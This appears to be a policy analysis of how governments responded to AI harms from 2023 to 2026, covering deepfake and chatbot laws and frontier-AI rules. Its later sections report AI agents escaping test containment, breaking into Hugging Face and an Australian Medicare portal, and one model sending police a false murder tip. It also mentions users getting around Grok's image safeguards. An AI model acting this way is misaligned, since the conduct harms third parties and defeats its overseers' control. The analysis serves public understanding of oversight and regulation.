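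Publishing a fix carries a risk because it shows attackers where the flaw was. In a study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks for about $1,000 each from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Defenders therefore need to deliver fixes quickly as well as find flaws early.

The Mythos case roughly fits the example. Anthropic's partners had a little under five months before Z.ai was due to release GLM-5.3's weights, around 28 August. Z.ai's two-week delay accounted for about a tenth of that time. The partners had longer if Anthropic was wrong to consider GLM-5.3 a near match for Mythos. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 is level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview came out.

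Some evidence from that summer suggested the danger was less urgent. British and American government testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking, although its safeguards didn't block misuse, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on about 20. But a few weeks later, in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 did much better than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark, scoring 54.4% to Kimi K3's 32.2%.

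### How outsiders grade the companies

For the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 index, independent experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators of safety practice. Anthropic came first with a C+, xAI and Meta each received a D, and DeepSeek and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) each received an F. Fortune reported the institute's conclusion that no major developer was adequately addressing the risks of advanced AI.

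These grades depend on the experts' judgement and largely on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive developer would score poorly. The institute's campaign for slower AI development also gives it a stake in the result.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve frameworks in more detail, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

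This method assesses what companies promise, not whether they keep their promises, so it would not show that xAI released a programming model despite its own honesty limit. Tests such as CAISI's and AISI's measure how models behave, but each covers one model and a few dangers at a time. They also provide little evidence about whether a company would delay a launch.

Imitation alone could also achieve little, because a developer that copied the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks would score only 52%.

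## Which harms to people led to AI laws

A law can force companies to take precautions they would never copy from a rival. Between 2023 and 2026, governments applied existing laws to AI or passed new ones after AI had hurt people who could describe what had happened to them. Most of these laws concern privacy, impersonation, sexual images or children, but legislators had no catastrophe to respond to when they wrote laws on catastrophic risk.

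### How long governments took

The table shows the time from the first widely reported event to an official action. A link is "documented" if officials or reporters connected the action to the event, and "inferred" if the main evidence is that the action followed the event.

| Harm | First prominent event | Official action | Time | Old or new law | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | ChatGPT leaks users' data, March 2023 | Italy restricts ChatGPT, March 2023 | 10 days | Old | Documented |
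| Voice cloning | Fake Biden phone call, January 2024 | US regulator rules that cloned voices need consent, February 2024 | 18 days | Old | Documented |
| Sexual images made with Grok | Users undress women and girls, from late December 2025 | UK investigates X, January 2026 | About 3 weeks | Old | Documented |
| Sexual images made with Grok | The same | EU agrees on a ban, May 2026 | Over 4 months (11 until it applied) | New | Documented |
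| Fake nude images of schoolgirls | Cases in New Jersey and Texas, October 2023 | US TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | 19 months (31 until platforms had to comply) | New | Documented |
| Chatbots harming minors | Lawsuit over a boy's death, October 2024 | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry, September 2025 | 11 months | Old | Inferred |
| Chatbots harming minors | The same | California's SB 243, October 2025 | 12 months | New | Documented |
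| Emotional dependence on chatbots | No single event | China's rules on human-like services, in force July 2026 | Unclear | New | Inferred |

Agencies that already had a suitable law acted within about three weeks in three cases out of four. It took between four and 19 months to agree on the three new laws that had a clear starting event.

These times depend heavily on which event we count from. The EU's ban looks fast if we count from the Grok images, but Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) dates the spread of AI undressing tools to 2017. The ban began to apply more than three years after September 2023, when families in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had made fake nude pictures of more than 20 girls. The table also leaves out harms that led to no official action, which makes governments look quicker than they are.

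### Old laws applied within weeks

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It cited the leak and also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages.

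OpenAI closed ChatGPT in Italy and reopened it about four weeks later. By then it had published more about how it used data, created a form Europeans could use to object, and begun asking users in Italy to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's permission, though a child could easily lie. OpenAI made these changes quickly because it would otherwise have lost the Italian market.

The Garante's penalty took longer and achieved less. The regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, 21 months after the leak, but a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

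In the American case, thousands of voters received a phone call on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, in which a fake copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on unwanted calls, so callers needed people's consent before using one. The FCC had begun looking into AI calls in November 2023, so the fake call probably hastened a decision officials were already considering.

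The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million, and a telephone company that carried them agreed to pay $1 million. The ruling gave callers a reason to stop, but it did not require companies that sell voice-cloning software to change anything.

### From school pictures to an American law

In October 2023, girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that boys had used AI to make nude pictures of them. The same month, a classmate in Aledo, Texas, did this to 14-year-old Elliston Berry and several of her friends. Berry's mother spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove the pictures. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, and one got tens of millions of views before the company took it down.

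Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act with Senator Amy Klobuchar in June 2024. Cruz said that the case of Berry, a schoolgirl, had prompted him, so the documented link is to her case rather than to the Swift images, though those had made the problem familiar to far more people. The House passed the bill 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent. It covers both real photographs and images created or altered with AI, as Mondaq explains. Platforms must also remove an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. They had a year to prepare, so a girl who was 14 at the time of the school cases was 16 or 17 before the removal rule took effect.

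The Act puts almost all of the burden on the people who share the images and the platforms that host them. It doesn't require a developer to stop its model from making the images.

### Grok and the European ban

Images made with xAI's Grok chatbot exposed that gap. In late December 2025, xAI gave Grok an image-editing feature, and users quickly began asking it to undress women and girls in ordinary photographs, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pregătește interzicerea aplicațiilor AI care generează imagini nud fără consimțământ* (2026). Grok posted the results publicly on X.

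AI Forensics, a nonprofit, studied Grok's images from the last week of December. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports that 53% showed people in "minimal attire". Most of these people appeared to be women, and 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. Another AI model estimated their ages, and some of the people pictured may have consented, so the study doesn't show how many images were illegal. Later estimates of the total number of sexualised images were in the millions.

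xAI had reason to expect this, since Grok was already undressing women on request in May 2025. In early January the company limited image generation on X to paying customers, and on 14 January X promised measures to end the production of sexualised deepfakes. AI Forensics found that users could still get around the restrictions six days later, according to Biometric Update's *EU to vote on banning sexualized deepfakes after X's Grok backlash*. xAI had chosen to patch the feature while people were using it. A rollback would have stopped the harm sooner, since xAI could have removed image editing altogether until it had working safeguards.

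Governments reacted faster than they had to the school cases. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The European Commission told X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026 (The Decoder, *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*), then opened its own investigation.

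Ofcom opened its investigation quickly but was still publishing updates on it in mid-October, nine months later (Ofcom, 2026).

Europe already had rules against users who made sexual deepfakes and platforms that spread them, but not against the tools used to make them. The Commission admitted this in an 11 March letter to a member of the European Parliament, according to Agenda Digitale's *AI Omnibus, così l'Europa vuole sradicare i deepfake sessuali* (2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped design the ban, told Entrevue that he wanted to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it" instead of reprimanding platforms.

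Legislators could act within months because a suitable bill was already in progress. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed simplifying the EU's AI Act and postponing some of its obligations. National governments and the Parliament both added the ban on sexualised AI deepfakes to that proposal in March, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, and Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole package without it. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, which AFP's *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) linked directly to the outrage over Grok. In June the Parliament gave final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

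Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale or use of AI systems to create nonconsensual sexual images of identifiable people or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators that lack adequate protection against such misuse, so unlike the American law, it applies to how developers build their products.

### Chatbots and minors

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. She alleged that the app had drawn him away from his family and not responded adequately when he wrote about harming himself.

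In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*. This made it easier for other families to sue. In August the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had discussed suicide with ChatGPT.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and four other families (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms were not public. Because of the settlement, no jury decided how far the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death, which would have been hard to establish because many things can contribute to a suicide.

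Both companies changed their products before the settlement. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI went further, announcing on 29 October 2025 that people under 18 would lose open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November and that it would start checking users' ages. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) attributes the decision to the lawsuits and pressure from regulators. The announcement came 20 months after Setzer's death and a year after his mother's lawsuit.

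The regulators had become involved only that autumn. On 11 September the FTC, which protects American consumers, ordered Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and three other companies to explain how they assessed and limited their chatbots' effects on children. The Raine lawsuit had been filed two weeks earlier, and Reuters had reported in August that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. The 2024 lawsuit was therefore at most one of several causes.

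An inquiry of this kind can strengthen later lawsuits, even though it doesn't punish anyone. Six days after the Garcia settlement, a lawyer asked the FTC for its internal assessments of how chatbots affect children. Law Street Media suggests that such records could help families show that a company should have foreseen the danger.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to "companion chatbots", which can meet a person's social needs. Their operators must:

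- tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was a person;
- follow a published procedure when a user expresses suicidal thoughts;
- remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours;
- take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images.

Lawsuits prompted California's politicians to pass new chatbot laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). People harmed by a violation of these laws can sue for at least $1,000 each time.

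In December 2025, China published draft rules on AI services that imitate human personalities, and the final version took effect on 15 July 2026. The rules aim to limit emotional dependence and protect minors. The American deaths may have influenced the timing, but there is no clear evidence that they did. Chinese officials also had their own reasons to worry about young people's use of technology, and in 2021 they had limited minors to about three hours of online games a week.

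### What the quick cases had in common

The victims in these cases were identifiable. Legislators could meet Elliston Berry or Megan Garcia, and their stories did not depend on forecasts. People also already understood why it was wrong to leak someone's data, impersonate a politician or circulate naked pictures of a schoolgirl, so officials did not need a new theory of how AI causes harm.

Having an existing statute or agency seems to have made the biggest difference to how quickly governments responded. The Garante and the FCC could each act without new legislation. The response to chatbot harms took longer, although the victims were just as identifiable, partly because courts first had to consider whether a developer was responsible for a chatbot's conversations.

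Most of the measures also put little burden on leading developers. Meta, Snap and TikTok supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The EU's ban exempts companies with effective safeguards, and many developers already tried to block such images. The rest of the same EU deal reduced their burden by delaying rules on high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI inside other products by a year.

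It is hard to tell whether low cost speeds up a law or whether obvious wrongs simply tend to have cheap remedies, but two California bills offer a useful comparison. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He had the same victims in mind and the same evidence, but AB 1064 would have been much more expensive for developers. Technology companies had lobbied against it, and Newsom objected that it might stop minors from using the chatbots entirely. Sixteen days later, Character.AI announced much the same restriction for conversations on its own service. This suggests that the industry could have coped with something stricter than SB 243, though it doesn't prove that AB 1064 was well written.

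Companies that stand to lose more from these laws do resist them. In July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against AI undressing tools. Masnick (2026), a critic of Musk, thinks xAI has a good case because Minnesota drafted the law so broadly that it is probably unconstitutional. Laws that governments write quickly after a scandal are at risk of being struck down in court.

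The cost to a company matters less when an agency can act alone. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, shut OpenAI out of the Italian market for a month, and it issued the order before anyone had time to lobby.

### Whether the laws changed products

The evidence of change is strongest in Italy and China. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents ahead of the new rules. The rules also applied to their close rivals, so neither company gave up customers to a Chinese competitor by complying.

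There is less evidence that the American law on intimate images has changed much. Before the 48-hour rule took effect, the FTC's chairman wrote to remind 15 large companies of it, including X (FTC, 2026). The agency then sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported. A violation can cost a company $53,088, according to the National Law Review. By late September the agency was still explaining how to complain, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026). The letters and the complaints page may have improved compliance, but confirming that would require figures on how quickly platforms remove images.

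Britain and the EU are only beginning to enforce their newest requirements. In September Ofcom warned companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. On the first day of the EU's ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But the Commission was still collecting comments on its guidelines. Many national authorities may also lack the legal powers to enforce the ban, according to Tech Policy Press, as cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, told Entrevue that the ban should at least force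 large companies to think more about safeguards.

Lawsuits seem to have changed chatbot products before any new law did. Character.AI restricted minors two months before SB 243 took effect, and its restrictions went further than the law required. The threat of further legislation probably contributed, because two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the company announced the restrictions.

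SB 243 also regulates procedures more than results. It arguably covers ChatGPT, and it requires a response to suicidal users, but it sets no maximum failure rate. OpenAI could therefore release GPT-5.6 Sol even though it did worse in tests on self-harm.

New lawsuits suggest that the problem continues, although many concern conversations that predate the companies' changes. In June, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported that Florida had sued OpenAI and that courts had rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots. In October, eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, and the law group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three new cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

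Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Besides facing lawsuits, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month because of computing and staff costs, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Kentucky and Pennsylvania were still suing it, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, and it hoped to resolve all the claims against it through the bankruptcy. People with unsettled claims may receive little if the bankruptcy sale raises too little money.

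## How governments responded to frontier AI risks and the incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, politicians who wanted rules for frontier models could cite forecasts but no victims, and their opponents could reply that no disaster had happened. Then AI agents broke into real organisations, and the responses showed how governments act when a forecast starts to come true.

### Laws written before the incidents

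In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down promptly. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

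Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, so it would miss small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used for something risky. He feared it would give the public "a false sense of security". He also worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

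His objection to judging models by size was reasonable, since smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. But the objection would not have mattered much in 2026, because the Hugging Face attack came from one of the largest developers and used a model about as big as its best product.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. They can change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million, less than the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing power to investigate the July attack.

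New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| Measure | Status on 4 December 2026 | Can it delay or stop a model? |
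|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | It could have, by barring release |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, it requires disclosure and makes developers follow their own rules |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, it requires disclosure and incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, the European Commission can restrict a model or order its recall |

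Illinois also addressed frontier risks in SB 315, and California added laws on auditing in September 2026. An audit improves on disclosure because someone outside the company checks its claims, but it delays a model only if the developer has to pass the audit before going ahead.

The EU's rules are the strongest in the table. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from the requirements. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, including with fines, on 2 August 2026.

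The EU deal that banned sexualised deepfakes also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. These systems include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The Commission had argued that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply, and that simpler rules would help Europe compete. The postponement did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, so the EU began enforcing its rules on frontier developers before those on high-risk systems.

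### When the US government took two models offline

The US government has no law written for stopping frontier models, but it used an export control to stop two of them in June 2026. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had launched that week. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure compliance, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

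Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had received only "verbal evidence" and that the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that other companies' models could also find (The Indian Express, *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*). The Commerce Department lifted the export controls about two and a half weeks later, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

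OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar abilities. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes this period as one of restrictions "with few rules or transparency".

As in Italy in 2023, officials with an applicable power could act within days, with real consequences for the developer. But the power suited a different problem, since the order dealt with foreigners using the models and would not have prevented American staff from running a badly contained test. It also set no standard for other developers. If Anthropic's account is right, the government took two products off the market over a weakness that barely mattered, and weeks later it had no comparable response to an actual break-in.

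### Australia finds that nobody broke the law

Australia's government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare statistics portal in June. OpenAI sent its notification to a low-level public email inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman about a week earlier without being formally told of the breach.

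The police did not open an investigation because nobody had reported a crime, and according to HeadTopics, the agent had broken no existing law. Criminal law usually requires that someone intended or knew about the act, which is hard to show when a company's software does something nobody asked for.

An Australian parliamentary committee with members from both main parties was already studying AI. In October it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted security agencies to have an early look at new models trained in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting.

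On 10 November, two months after OpenAI's email, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate government review. He announced mandatory safety standards and a regulator that can impose penalties. Some of the recommendations are more tentative than his announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another is that officials examine options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings.

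Australia responded quickly to a breach that Albanese called minor, but it had not passed a law. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that the government expected parliament to pass one in early 2027. Australia is also a small market with no leading developer, so a company that disliked its rules could withdraw its products at little cost.

### American and European investigators ask for documents

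In mid-October the FTC, the US consumer regulator, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. The subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, demanded records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also planned to question senior executives under oath. In September its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested that developers should be liable when agents in their security tests hack somebody.

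The companies have to answer an FTC subpoena, but the agency's main power is to sue over unfair or deceptive practices, so it could punish a company that misled customers about safety. It has no general power to approve training runs or set rules for containing them.

The EU started earlier. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, received them. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, after finding the information they had volunteered insufficient (Hardwareluxx, *Hugging-Face-Hack*).

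Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the case as the first test of the EU's powers. The AI Act may not apply, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If courts reject that reading, the EU's strongest powers will not apply before a model goes on sale, which is when the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

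On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about AI incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). An investigation could follow, but the Commission had not announced a breach or a penalty.

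California's SB 53 already required developers to report incidents, but it defines them narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore argue that it need not report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The definition leaves out most near misses, which are the incidents developers can learn from with the least harm.

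### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to set up internal controls on what their models can do, form teams to run those controls, work with outside auditors and have an independent committee oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The same day he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

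The accord had no published milestones until officials met the signatories on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company is to hire an auditor and announce a process for checking that its models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls and will "aim" to hold their first committee meetings.

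These promises address the right problem, since agents reached other companies' systems in unexpected ways. But the first deadline falls more than five months after the Hugging Face attack, and by then OpenAI had paused its training twice and cut it off from the internet. The companies also write their own standards and face no stated penalty for missing a date.

In September, after Trump hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, the White House also announced a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. Amodei welcomes it in his November essay. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It does not require either country to slow down, and a government can only pass on incidents that its companies have found and reported.

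### How competition shapes what governments will do

Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Vice President JD Vance said on the day of the accord that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Officials often justify this approach by saying the country must stay ahead of China, which is the "someone else will build it" argument applied to countries.

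The administration has not followed that reasoning consistently. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Selling China the chips would shorten America's lead and so leave American developers less time for precautions. Leaders of both parties in the House now support adding tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill.

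Competition between American states also affects how they regulate AI. Newsom was protecting an industry that could move to another state. A single federal law would remove that worry, but most federal proposals so far would have replaced state rules with weaker ones or none.

### Attempts to override state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws he considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

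A presidential order cannot repeal a state law, but the administration's pressure has had some effect. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). In May Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while the Justice Department and xAI were suing over the original. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the FTC has proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws.

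Since the incidents, Congress has instead considered bills that would limit state AI laws. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding requirements on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. On 19 November, Trahan proposed keeping any state law that protects people better than the federal one, but Obernolte had not agreed to the change. In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

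### The case for restraint, and the case against voluntary promises

Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, argues that one national standard would be easier to obey than 50 state ones. Some state laws require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. Small companies find such conflicts hardest to manage and may leave a state (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

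The argument is stronger for ordinary AI products than for frontier models. A law that applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations affects a handful of very rich companies, and California and New York already have similar rules. A better argument for restraint is that nobody yet knows which tests or safeguards work, so a detailed law could require the wrong ones for years. Officials can also misjudge a technical risk, as they did with Anthropic in June. These are reasons to write a law with clear standards of evidence and revise it regularly, not to leave the decision to the developers.

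In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others made the opposing case. They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory standards and independent audits.

The accord, signed two weeks later, fits their description. It does not limit how capable a model may become or how quickly a developer may build the next one, so the reward for finishing first is unchanged. A signatory that maintains its controls loses time to one that neglects them. The accord could still help if auditors showed each company what its rivals were doing, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies stop more readily when they can see others stop. But the milestones announced in December do not include publishing the auditors'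 findings.

### Congress after the November warnings

Democratic senators responded within a day after staff at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that they feared their companies' unreleased models. Mark Kelly asked for "independent examiners in these companies, now". Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). Representative Greg Casar wanted the employees to speak directly to the public (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*).

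Bernie Sanders called for the strictest measures. On 2 December he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He plans to reintroduce a bill in January that would ban superintelligent systems and pause work on other advanced ones until new safety rules exist (Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026)).

None of these statements had become law by 4 December. Democrats won both chambers in November and will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives from January. But any binding law will still need Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Some Republicans may provide it, since a Republican co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* judges that the election and growing public concern have made safety legislation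 more likely.

### What would have prevented a repetition

OpenAI's second escape came on 20 September, ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so it offers a rough test of each response.

| Response | Does it bind developers? | Could it have prevented the September escape? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Probably not, because it enforces rules that developers write themselves |
| EU requests for information | Yes, though its reach over tests is disputed | No, the first requests had gone out four weeks earlier |
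| FTC subpoenas | Yes, but only to provide evidence | No, they came afterwards |
| White House accord | No | Possibly, if its controls had been working by then |
| Australia's planned standards | Not yet | Possibly, if they had covered tests abroad |
| US–China channel | No | No, it passes on news of incidents |

Even SB 1047 might not have been enough. Its ban on risky models exempted reasonable testing, and both incidents caused far less damage than the bill's threshold. Its shutdown requirement would have been more useful, because a regulator could have treated the failure of OpenAI's automatic stop in September as a violation.

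A rule requiring an outside inspector to test a developer's containment before training restarts after an escape would have had a better chance of preventing the second escape. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August on its own judgement, and searched its remaining connections thoroughly only after the second escape. An inspector doing that search in August would probably have kept the run on hold. Inspectors can miss things too, but they would not have been under pressure to keep training on schedule.

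No government had adopted such a rule by 4 December. OpenAI's own decision to train its frontier models offline was the measure most likely to prevent another escape of this kind, but no law stops the company from reversing that decision or requires other developers to train offline. In October, Engadget reported that Anthropic's models had tried to get into government websites and that one had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.
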